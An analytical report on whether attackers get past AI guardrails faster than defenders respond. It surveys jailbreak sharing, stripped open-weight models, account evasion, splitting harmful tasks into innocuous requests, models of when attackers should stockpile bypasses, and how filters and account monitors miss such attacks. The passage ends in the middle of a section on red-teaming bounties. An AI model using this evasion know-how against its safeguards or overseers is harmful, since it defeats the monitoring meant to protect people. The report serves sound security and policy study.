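# Do attackers get past AI safeguards faster than defenders can respond?

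## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Companies that run AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini try to stop those models from helping people do serious harm. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, screen the text that goes in and comes out, and close the accounts of users who break the rules. People have looked for ways around these safeguards since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and many of them publish what they find. Security researchers often say this contest favors attackers, because someone who wants to misuse a model can get past its safeguards before defenders have found, reported and fixed the weakness.

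Suppose a company releases a new model on a Monday, and two people start work on it that morning. One wants its help with software that steals passwords. He already belongs to a chat group whose members share ways to get past the safeguards of earlier models, and by evening someone there has posted one that works on the new model. When the company closes his account on Wednesday, he gets another. The other is a university researcher who wants to find the same weakness so that the company can fix it. The terms of service forbid the testing she plans, so she writes to the company for permission and asks her university's lawyers what might happen if the company doesn't reply. She starts testing in the third week.

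The example is loaded because it assumes that the chat group has something that works within hours, that nobody from the company is reading the same chat, and that the man could not have got his software some other way. People who disagree about the claim mostly disagree about assumptions like these.

### Models, guardrails and ways past them

Defenders' options depend largely on where a model runs. A hosted model stays on the servers of its provider, the company that runs it and sets its rules, and people use it through an app or by sending requests from their own software. The provider can monitor use, change the model overnight or cut off a user. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines.

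*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, sets out seven levels of access between fully closed and fully open. Whether users can download a model's weights matters most for misuse, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A host can give every user a fix at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install one. Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model far more easily than they can defeat those of a hosted one. In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safety filters removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That count is based on tags and does not show how many of the models could do much damage.

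The claim that attackers are faster than defenders applies to hosted models. It doesn't fit open-weight models, because there is no account to close and users have no reason to accept a fix. For those models, the questions are how capable they were at release and who gains most from having them.

In this report, a guardrail is any measure a provider uses to stop a model from giving harmful help. The main kinds are refusals learned in training, filters that check requests and answers, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. Providers increasingly layer them so that if one fails, another may still catch the request. Guardrails also sometimes block legitimate requests. These are wrongful refusals, and tightening guardrails usually produces more of them.

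A bypass, or jailbreak, is any input or procedure that gets a model to give help that its guardrails should block. It seldom works every time. It may fail on some requests or work only one time in five, so any success rate depends on how many tries the attacker had. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Those tests appear to concern prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, so the figure is only a rough guide to what a user can get from a model directly.

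Account evasion means getting or keeping access to a model despite a ban, a regional limit or an identity check, whereas a bypass changes what the model will answer. Someone who wants to misuse a hosted model over weeks needs both. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that contacts a hosted model while it runs, and note that a provider can easily disrupt it by suspending the attacker's account.

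### Three groups of defenders

"Attacker" here fairly clearly means a person or group that seeks a model's help for harmful purposes. "Defender" is much less clear, because writers use it for at least three groups with very different work, powers and problems.

Model providers are one group of defenders. They see the traffic on their own models, can test them without anyone's permission, and can change the guardrails for all users at once. When people call providers slow, they mean that providers take too long to notice and close a bypass after it starts to spread. The main constraints on a provider are cost, the wrongful refusals that a hasty fix causes, and its inability to see anything beyond its own servers.

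Testers are outside researchers who look for weaknesses in guardrails in order to get them fixed, and their difficulty is getting permission. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, wrote that the terms of service at leading AI companies prohibited independent study of most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Breaching the terms can also bring a lawsuit. The paper describes researchers putting off work, picking safer and less important problems, or showing their findings only to a few close contacts. Much of this comes from informal talks among the authors and their colleagues, so it is better evidence of what worried people in the field in early 2024 than of how often companies punished anyone. The paper proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue testers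 who follow stated rules. The idea comes from computer security, where the US Department of Justice had advised in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith research.

Security workers use AI models to help protect computer systems. Their ordinary work includes finding flaws in software and analysing hostile code, and a request for help with either can look exactly like an attacker's. In July 2026, for instance, guardrails on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's staff as they tried to investigate a break-in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). One answer is trusted access, which gives verified users fewer restrictions than the public.

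The claim can easily be true of one group of defenders and false of another. A provider might close a bypass within a day while a tester waits months for permission to look for it. The groups also don't always want the same thing. A stricter filter helps the provider against attackers but may take away a tool that a hospital's security team relies on.

### Five assertions in one

The claim also bundles together several assertions that need different evidence:

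1. Attackers find bypasses before defenders do.
2. Attackers already belong to the communities where bypasses and ways around account bans circulate.
3. Law, ethics, terms of use and limited access hold defenders back, while attackers ignore them.
4. Bypasses go on working long enough for attackers to use them.
5. The help that attackers get this way adds to the harm they could have done without it.

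Attackers who can't find a bypass themselves can copy one that others have posted, so a person could doubt that attackers are better than defenders at discovering bypasses and still believe they have a head start. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 bypass prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. The prompts came from 803 accounts. But the researchers could access these places, so a provider's staff presumably could too. The count also doesn't show why people shared the prompts, since a bored student and a fraudster may post the same text.

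Limits on defenders are a possible cause of the head start, so this part of the claim differs slightly from the others. Testers might well face bans and legal threats even if attackers gained nothing from the delay. The limits also work in different ways. A law applies to both attackers and researchers, but they differ in how much they fear it. An access programme that admits few applicants delays only the people who apply.

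Whether a bypass lasts "long enough" depends on what the attacker wants to do with it. Someone who wants a single convincing letter needs only a few minutes. Someone running a month-long intrusion needs the model to keep cooperating, and the account to stay open, for most of that time. A provider that takes three days to respond is too late to stop the letter but quite possibly in time to disrupt the intrusion.

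How much harm a bypass adds is the hardest question to settle. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for how much a model's release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same comparison applies to a bypass, which adds little if a search engine or an open-weight model would have given the attacker the same help. The baseline also changes as open-weight models improve. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. By August, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 paper on open-weight models, suggested that the open ones had already caught up in some domains. Bengio and colleagues also found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks, mostly to speed up or enlarge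 methods they already had. They could not determine how much AI had increased the number of attacks, because better detection would also raise the recorded number.

The claim loses most of its importance without these last two assertions. If a bypass stops working within an hour, or provides only information the attacker could have found in a library book, the attacker is still ahead of the defenders, but that lead hardly matters.

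### How this differs from the balance of cyber attack and defence

People often confuse the claim with the broader question of whether AI helps attackers of computer systems more than defenders. That question is about what is usually called the offence–defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers or defenders in a given field.

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) concluded that AI would probably favour attackers over defenders in cybersecurity as a whole in the short term. Tools that find flaws or write code can help either side. But attackers can tolerate unreliable tools because a failed attempt does them little harm and one success is enough, whereas a defender who installs a faulty automatic repair may bring down the system. Defenders are also slow to install repairs that already exist, and the paper cites an average of 471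 days for hospital systems. Guo, Potter and colleagues thought the balance could later shift towards defenders if AI becomes able to write and check repairs by itself and defenders get early access to new models.

Hardly any of this has to do with guardrails. A hospital that takes 471 days to install a repair is exposed whether the intruder uses a hosted model with its guardrails bypassed, an open-weight model or no AI at all. The two questions can therefore have opposite answers. Providers might close every bypass within an hour, and AI could still favour attackers, who could turn to open-weight models. Defenders could also gain overall while bypasses circulate freely, if software makers used the same models to find and fix their flaws first. The claim about guardrails also covers more than computer security, since guardrails are meant to block help with fraud and biological weapons too,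 and the people who defend against those do quite different work.

Guo and colleagues' case for a short-term attacker advantage is thus weak evidence that guardrails fail faster than providers can fix them. The two questions are still connected, because guardrails can affect the overall balance between attackers and defenders if providers give security workers early access to a capable model and keep attackers away from it. That early access is worth less if attackers gain access anyway.

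### The three main views

Some people think attackers have the advantage because they need only one weakness, share what they find, and aren't slowed down by rules. People who take this view expect bypasses to appear faster than fixes, whatever the provider does.

Another view gives the advantage to the provider, at least for hosted models. The provider sees the requests, can close accounts, and can use one report of a weakness to protect every user. Supporters of this view can accept that bypasses are common. They disagree with the first camp about how long a bypass survives once people start using it at any scale, and about how much an attacker can get done before the provider notices, both of which could in principle be measured.

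The remaining view is that guardrails hinder defenders more than attackers, where "defenders" nearly always means security workers. This can be true whichever side is faster. Providers could fix bypasses promptly, for example, and guardrails could still hinder hospital security teams more than criminals, who have other tools. This view mainly leads to a different remedy, either looser rules for verified users or more open-weight models that defenders can run themselves.

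That remedy was in dispute by July 2026. The chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose stated aim was to give defenders "open, frontier tools they can trust and control". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, answered the same day, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). He agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but rejected the idea that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the reverse was at least as likely where attackers have a strong built-in advantage. He argued that rigorous testing before release should be used to determine whether an open model raises the risk.

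## The view that attackers hold the advantage

The idea that attackers start ahead is older than AI models. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who was applying economics to computer security, quantified their advantage in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001).

### One bug among a million

Anderson imagines a large product, such as Windows 2000, with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer that holds a list of informers. He has a day job, so he manages 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian works for the army and has to find the bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

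If software has a million bugs and each turns up once in a billion hours of testing, a tester finds a bug about once every thousand hours. Paddy, the attacker, tests for about 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, tests for about 10 million hours a year and finds about 10,000. But those are only 1 percent of the million, so there is about a 1 percent chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug.

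Anderson says that in his first year Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10 percent chance of finding Paddy's. Those figures would require 100,000,000 hours of testing, so Anderson seems to be off by a factor of ten. Correcting the error strengthens his argument. With the printed figures, Brian would probably find Paddy's first bug within ten years. With the corrected ones, his chance of finding it in that time is below 10 percent, and Paddy would by then have about ten bugs, nine of them unknown to Brian. Brian would need about 690 million hours of testing in a year for an even chance of finding one particular bug. Anderson adds that Brian's reports would pile up so fast that Microsoft would stop reading them.

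The result depends on different testers finding different bugs, which the example ensures by making every bug equally hard to find. If a few bugs were much easier to find than the rest, both men would find those early, and Brian would know about more of the bugs Paddy finds. Anderson says the real statistics are more complicated but thinks the conclusion holds for anything large and complex.

Anderson considers three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. First, perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs 100 volunteers, or has to swap findings on a grey market, but his effort is still tiny compared with Brian's. Communities that share bypasses could pool findings in the same way for people who misuse AI models. Second, one repair might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler might if half of them were the same kind of memory error. A provider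 hopes for something similar when it trains a filter on a whole family of bypasses. Third, the part of the system that matters for security could be small enough to search completely. Anderson doubted that software makers would accept this, because it makes work harder for the developers they want to attract. This approach is even less promising for a guardrail, which has to judge anything a person might type.

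Some of the people best placed to find flaws may also prefer not to report them. Anderson describes the head of a US agency whose staff have found a flaw in Windows. Telling Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency's head would get credit for the spying but would probably never hear about foreign operations against American targets. An intelligence agency that found a reliable way around an AI model's safeguards would face much the same choice.

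Incentives also affect how hard companies try to prevent fraud. Anderson writes that when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong in the United States, while the customer had to prove the bank wrong in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. US banks spent less on security than European ones and suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well. An AI provider is in some ways closer to the British banks. When a fraudster uses its model to write a letter, the recipient loses the money, although bad publicity and regulators give the provider other reasons to care.

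### What each side can afford to get wrong

Paddy's advantage comes from the size of the search. Guo and colleagues argue that attackers have a short-term advantage for reasons that don't depend on search, and some of those reasons apply to guardrails better than others.

The unequal consequences of failure carry over fairly directly to AI safeguards. Wrongful refusals and missed harmful requests both hurt the provider, while an attacker who fails usually just gets a refusal and tries something else. If a bypass works one time in five and the tries are independent, ten tries give an 89 percent chance of at least one success.

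Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools more easily than defenders can, and this remains true with AI. A fraudster can throw away nine bad letters and send the tenth, but a defender needs to know when a detector will be wrong, which is hard to predict with AI.

The argument that defenders are slow to repair flaws applies less well to AI safeguards. Guo and colleagues point out that attackers can learn about a flaw from the announcement of a software fix, then attack everyone who hasn't installed the fix yet. A fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once, so attackers don't get this opportunity.

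Guo and colleagues also apply a version of Anderson's argument to AI, as a hypothesis. AI tools search partly at random, so attackers and defenders who examine the same software may find different flaws, and the defenders may repair ones that the attackers never found. Guo and colleagues concede that large organisations have far more computing power and expertise than most attackers, and that some ways of building software rule out whole classes of flaw. Their argument isn't based on measurements, and it concerns software rather than AI safeguards, but it does explain why a provider's larger budget wouldn't guarantee that it stays ahead of attackers.

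### A proof that guardrails must fail

A stronger claim is that no set of guardrails could ever be complete, however much a provider spends. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) offers a mathematical proof of this claim. Apostol Vassilev works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his paper in May 2026. NIST's announcement, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* (2026), summarized the result as meaning that some prompt will always get a model to disregard its rules, and the attacker only has to find it.

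The proof adapts a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics. Vassilev begins with an ideal model that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy determines which prompts should be blocked. There are infinitely many such prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to the front of the longest one produces a longer one that should also be blocked. He treats the guardrails as a procedure that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it.

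He then takes a blocked prompt, *x*, and considers the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through all prompts and all proofs until it finds a proof of the statement that the checker accepts, and then prints the prompt that the proof is about. That program consists of some fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For large *n* the program is much shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so for large *n* the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

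Vassilev's theorem proves less than the announcement suggests. The checker can't verify how long a program has to be to print a given prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. By Vassilev's definition, the policy blocks the prompts in the proof. He concludes from the theorem that some prompts will evade any policy, but he doesn't show how that follows. A guardrail that refused every prompt would be useless, but nobody could get past it. A theorem that guardrails must fail would therefore have to assume something about how useful the model remains, and this one doesn't.

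Vassilev extends the result to real models, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a list could in principle classify every one. But he points out that nobody has the resources to test them all, and that people can phrase the same request in practically endless ways. These points are better evidence of an attacker advantage than the theorem is.

Even if the conclusion is correct, the proof gives no method for finding the prompt, as Vassilev stresses, and no estimate of how much effort the search would take. It would apply equally to a guardrail that an attacker can defeat in ten minutes and one that takes ten years. Vassilev advises providers to keep looking for bypasses, update their guardrails and prepare to recover from failures, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He also warns that when hackers find a weakness in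 one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in another system that shares it. So a bypass may still be useful elsewhere even if one provider quickly repairs its own model.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is more explicit about the limits of such proofs. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides whether each may run. He proves that no set of rules backed by machine-checkable evidence can permanently clear every safe program, although a gatekeeper who watches programs run will eventually catch any that performs a forbidden action. He says his theorems cover worst cases and give no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty was "adversarial rather than typical". This gives providers limited reassurance, because attackers look for untypical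 cases. The same practical question remains of how hard those cases are to find.

In experiments in 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks to published defences got past most of the defences they tried. A guardrail's score against older bypasses is therefore a poor guide to how well it would stop an attacker who has studied it.

### Bypasses held in reserve

Even tests with determined attackers could overrate guardrails if the best attackers are holding back their bypasses. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an online essay, suggests that some may be. A bypass can lose value over time, since the provider may improve its filters or someone else may find and report the same bypass. Using a bypass also makes it more likely to be discovered. Meanwhile, models become more capable, and a bypass is worth more on a better model. An attacker who expects a bypass to keep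 working may therefore do well to save it.

The essay includes a simple model of this choice. Suppose a bypass has a half-life of *h* months, meaning that its chance of still working halves every *h* months. Suppose also that models double in capability every *τ* months and that each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can earn, so that a bypass worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting *Δ* months, compared with using the bypass now, is then

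*U*(*Δ*) = (1 + *Δ*/*τ*) × 2^(−*Δ*/*h*)

The first factor grows as models improve, and the second shrinks as the bypass ages. Their product is greatest after a wait of *h*/ln 2 − *τ* months, where ln 2 is about 0.69. If that number is negative, the attacker should use the bypass immediately. The writer sets *τ* at 4.3 months, based on measurements by the research organisation METR of the length of tasks AI models can complete. With that value, waiting benefits the attacker only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

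| Half-life of the bypass | Best wait | Expected value, with immediate use as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | none | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 |

A half-life of six months gives only a weak reason to wait, and a criminal who needs money this month would probably ignore it. At two years the reason is strong. In Anderson's extreme example, Brian has a 1 percent chance each year of finding Paddy's bug, which gives the bug a half-life of about 69 years. The essay cites an estimate that real software flaws unknown to the maker survive for a median of about five years. Bypasses probably don't last as long, since providers retrain their filters and replace whole models. But researchers can observe the lifetimes only of bypasses that somebody has already posted or used, so nobody outside the groups that might hold unused ones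 can measure how long those last.

If the writer is right, measurements overstate how robust safeguards are, because tests and monitoring only pick up attacks that people are willing to reveal. The writer also expects new attackers, since skilled hackers may have ignored AI models that were too weak to be worth the trouble. A guardrail could then hold for a year and fail just after the release of a much more capable model, when failure would do the most damage.

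There is little direct evidence for any of this. The writer finds it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are stockpiling bypasses but doesn't identify one. The idea is also hard to test, because strong attacks would be scarce whether attackers were saving them or guardrails had improved. The model depends on providers responding to new attacks. Where they don't, as with new AI models that still fall to well-known bypasses, an attacker loses nothing by using a bypass immediately. A saved bypass does no harm until it is used, so the argument matters mainly for how far to trust today's test results when deciding whether to release a stronger model.

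### A bypass is not a software bug

Anderson's analogy fits hosted AI models least well on secrecy. Paddy, the attacker, tests his own copy of Windows where Brian, the defender, can't watch him, so Brian learns of the bug only by finding it himself or noticing the break-in. An attacker using a hosted model has no private copy to test. Every attempt, including failed ones, passes through the provider's servers, so the provider may see the search for a flaw as well as the attack. If Brian could notice Paddy's search, he would no longer have to find that one bug among a million himself.

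This also changes the old argument that an attacker needs only one success while the defender has to stop everything. The argument holds for the single letter, but in a month-long intrusion the provider needs to notice the attacker only once. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider spots one in every hundred harmful requests that get past its filters. Someone who makes ten such requests has about a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed, but someone who makes 500 has less than a 1 percent chance.

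The calculation treats each request as an independent chance of being caught, which may overstate the chance of detection. A working bypass has already gotten past some guardrail, and if monitoring misjudges it the same way every time, the five-hundredth request is no riskier than the first. Detection also matters less to an attacker who can easily get another account. So the case for an attacker advantage is strongest for short jobs and for attackers who can easily replace their accounts. For long operations, it needs evidence that providers are failing to notice attacks, and the number of bugs or bypasses doesn't show that.

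### A contest between AI agents

Arguments like Guo and colleagues' imply that AI agents should do better at attack than at defence. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested this in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training site for security skills. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes to break into the other team's machine while protecting their own. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The defending agent had full control of its team's machine, while the attacking agent started with only its target's address.

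Attackers broke in on 13 of 46 attempts (28.3 percent), and defenders repaired at least one weakness in 25 of 46 cases (54.3 percent). A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.019), and on this comparison defence looks much easier.

But the defending agents often damaged what they were protecting, for instance by changing working remote-login settings. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if the machine's services also stayed up throughout, the success rate fell to 23.9 percent. When they also required that nobody had broken in, it fell to 15.2 percent. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent, but 46 attempts are too few to show that the two sides were equal. Under the strictest definition, the data are consistent with anything from a small defensive lead to an attacking lead of about 30 percentage points.

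Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but only 7 count as fully defended under the strictest definition, which also requires a repair and uninterrupted service. Twelve matches ended in draws, and people sometimes had to step in to redirect the agents. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt that software.

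The contest is some evidence against a built-in attacker advantage when both sides have the same model and start at the same moment. It is weak evidence about slow repair because, as Balassone and colleagues acknowledge, a 15-minute match on identical machines leaves out the months that a hospital takes to install a fix. It is even weaker evidence about guardrails, since nobody had to get past a model's safeguards, share a bypass or replace a closed account, and no provider was watching. The model also dates from May 2025, so the results may not reflect what later agents can do on either side.

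The paper found that repairing a weakness was much easier than repairing it without breaking something people needed, and the apparent winner depended on which of these the researchers counted. Guardrails raise the same problem, because a filter can block most attacks and also many legitimate requests. If a provider publishes only the share of attacks blocked, that figure, like the 54.3 percent, leaves out the damage to legitimate use.

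## The view that the provider holds the advantage

Attackers have to search for bypasses on the provider's servers, where it can watch them. People who think the provider holds the advantage therefore expect it to close most bypasses before attackers get much use out of them.

### What the provider can see and change

Each request is linked to an account, so a provider that learns of a bypass can search its records for other people who used it, to the extent that its privacy rules allow it to keep those records.

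The provider can also look inside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Anthropic built to do this. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, on its way to each word, and the probe looks for patterns in them that tend to accompany harmful answers. Users get only the finished text. On a mid-sized model, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a small separate filter model needs roughly 8 billion. A provider can therefore run the probe on every conversation and save the checks that need more computation for suspicious ones.

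Retraining a large model is slow and costly, so the refusals it has learned often lag months behind the newest bypasses (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025, *JailbreaksOverTime*). A separate filter is small enough to retrain every week. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its filter. Staff list the permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. A model turns the list into a large set of examples, and the filter learns from those. To cover a new danger, staff change the list and generate more examples.

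Providers also have versions of their models without guardrails, which attackers usually can't get, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. Anthropic uses such a version to write harmful training examples and to judge how serious a bypass is, by comparing the bypassed answer with the unguarded model's. Attackers can't make that comparison. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the same research, points out that someone with a bypassed answer about a dangerous substance could test it only by trying to follow it. This is less of a handicap in computer crime, where an attacker can test code by running it.

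### How many uses a bypass is good for

Suppose the provider notices each use of a bypass with probability *q* and repairs the weakness at once. The chance that it first notices on the *n*th use is (1 − *q*)^(*n*−1) × *q*, so attackers get 1/*q* uses on average. If *q* is 2 percent, that average is 50 uses. At that rate, the provider would have an even chance of closing the bypass by the 35th use, and only about one bypass in a hundred would still work after 228 uses.

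Those 50 uses are the total for everyone, so if 50 members of a chat group try the bypass once each, they have used up its expected life. A bypass used 1,000 times a day would last a little over an hour, while one used once a week by a single careful group would last nearly a year. Sharing a bypass helps newcomers but shortens the time it works, so the attackers with most to lose have a reason to keep theirs private.

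If a repair takes *d* days and attackers use the bypass *r* times a day, the average number of uses rises from 1/*q* to 1/*q* + *rd*. With 1,000 uses a day and a three-day repair, the average is 3,050, and nearly all of those uses happen after the provider knows about the problem. Doubling the detection rate would prevent 25 uses, while finishing the repair a day sooner would prevent 1,000. For the group that uses its bypass once a week, better detection matters more than faster repair, because a three-day delay gives it less than one extra use.

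A repair may also block the bypass the provider saw but not a slightly altered one. If each repair has only a one-in-five chance of blocking the altered versions too, attackers get five rounds on average instead of one.

| Assumptions, with *q* averaging 2 percent | Average uses |
|---|---|
| Immediate repair that holds | 50 |
| Immediate repair, but only one in five holds | 250 |
| Three-day repair at 1,000 uses a day | 3,050 |
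| Three-day repair at 1,000 uses a day, one in five holds | 15,250 |
| Immediate repair, but half of bypasses have *q* = 3.9 percent and half 0.1 percent | 513 |

The last row is perhaps the most awkward for the provider, because the average detection rate is still 2 percent but the bypasses it hardly ever notices last so long that they make up most of the total. Attackers will also tend to keep the bypasses that go unnoticed, so a provider that measures *q* on the ones it has caught will overestimate *q*.

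Harmful requests are harder to notice than the formula implies, because harmless ones vastly outnumber them. On a service that handles ten million requests a day, a filter that wrongly flags one in a thousand would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. A person, or a slower and better model, has to sort through the flagged requests before the provider knows which are harmful.

### Filters go out of date

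Whether repairs generalise depends on how quickly bypasses change. To study this, Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 bypass prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the bypasses came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, after Piet's group discarded about two thirds of the prompts it took from there as unsuitable. The rest came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted bypasses and voted on them. The harmless prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

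The researchers trained a filter on the first month of data and did not update it. At first it missed 0.2 percent of the bypasses, but nine months later it missed 5.5 percent. They then tried retraining it every week. The current filter labelled that week's prompts as harmful or harmless, and the next one was trained on those labels as if they were correct. Over the whole period, this cut the share of bypasses missed from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent, with the filter set to flag one harmless prompt in a thousand. Having people label every prompt did no better.

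A filter that trains on its own labels could easily become less accurate over time, and this one did worse when it started with only one week of labelled data. With a full month of labelled data, the method worked because bypasses changed slowly in 2023, so each week's new ones were similar enough to the old ones for the current filter to detect them.

Part of that slowness probably comes from how the researchers built the data. Only 76 distinct bypasses from JailbreakChat met their criteria. They drew ten a day from these, favouring popular and rising ones, to simulate what people might have used, so the same prompts recur often. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers neither know about the filter nor try to get around it, which is much more realistic for people who copy a prompt from a website than for a determined group.

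The researchers tested the filter on two families of machine-generated bypasses that were missing from its training data. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 10 percent of one family and 14 percent of the other. A second method, active monitoring, caught 51 and 79 percent, respectively. When a request draws a harmful answer, whatever the prompt looks like, this method swaps in ten other harmful questions and checks whether the model answers those too. Only someone who sees the traffic can do this on live requests.

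Active monitoring wrongly flagged about 1 percent of harmless prompts, too many for automatic blocking, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could then add new bypasses to the fast filter's training data. On this evidence, a provider can keep up with bypasses that evolve in public with little effort, but needs people and slower tools for new kinds. The bypasses studied are from 2023, though, and each fits in a single message.

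### Misuse spread over many requests

Some misuse doesn't involve bypassing safeguards. Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used models to write cover letters and prepare interview answers. Each request was ordinary, and the fraud was apparent only from the whole series.

To measure the problem, the researchers needed questions that were dangerous enough for well-guarded models to refuse and too hard for a weak open-weight model. About 1 percent of 4,800 machine-written candidates qualified, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, answered only 1.3 percent correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. The best conventional bypass they tried raised that to 18.7 percent. When a weak model spread the task over harmless-looking requests and combined the answers,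 the figure was 50.6 percent. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, and answering a multiple-choice question is far easier than carrying out a dangerous project. Still, the guardrails held up fairly well against conventional bypasses and much less well against this method.

Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the spread-out requests. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, scored 0.71 on conventional bypasses and 0.60 on the spread-out requests. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

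Their alternative evaluates the whole account instead of a single request. For each user, the system selects the 30 most suspicious requests from a history of up to 400 and passes them to a second model, which classifies the user as likely harmful or not. The score rose only slightly with a small second model, from 0.76 to 0.79, but rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one, Meta's Llama-3-70B. The harmless users in this test were asking about neighbouring topics in biology and security, so they were harder to distinguish from attackers than ordinary users would be.

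A score of 0.86 is far too low for a provider to close accounts automatically. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker. Even a much better monitor, one that caught 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, would be wrong about more than 99 percent of the accounts it flagged. The monitor in the study also flagged more innocent users when harmful requests made up a smaller share of an attacker's traffic. It is more useful for choosing which accounts to examine more closely.

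The approach assumes that the provider can tell which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues admit that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts, but argue that new accounts take money and effort to set up, that providers could ask for stronger proof of identity or payment, and that rapid switching may itself look odd. They also point to a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split intrusions into plausible-looking requests and the company responded in part by banning the accounts involved. Anthropic didn't specify how the attackers divided their work among accounts, so the case shows that providers can act against accounts, but not how well this works when attackers rotate between them.

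### Anthropic's filters under attack

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its filters and published the results. The outsiders look for a universal bypass, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a subject. Anthropic worries most about universal bypasses because a dangerous project involves many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with each.

For the first test, which publications from 2024 and early 2025 called a prototype, the company invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model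 would give. One report seemed to succeed, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in how it had connected the filter to the model. Real services have such faults too, and a test of the filter alone would miss them.

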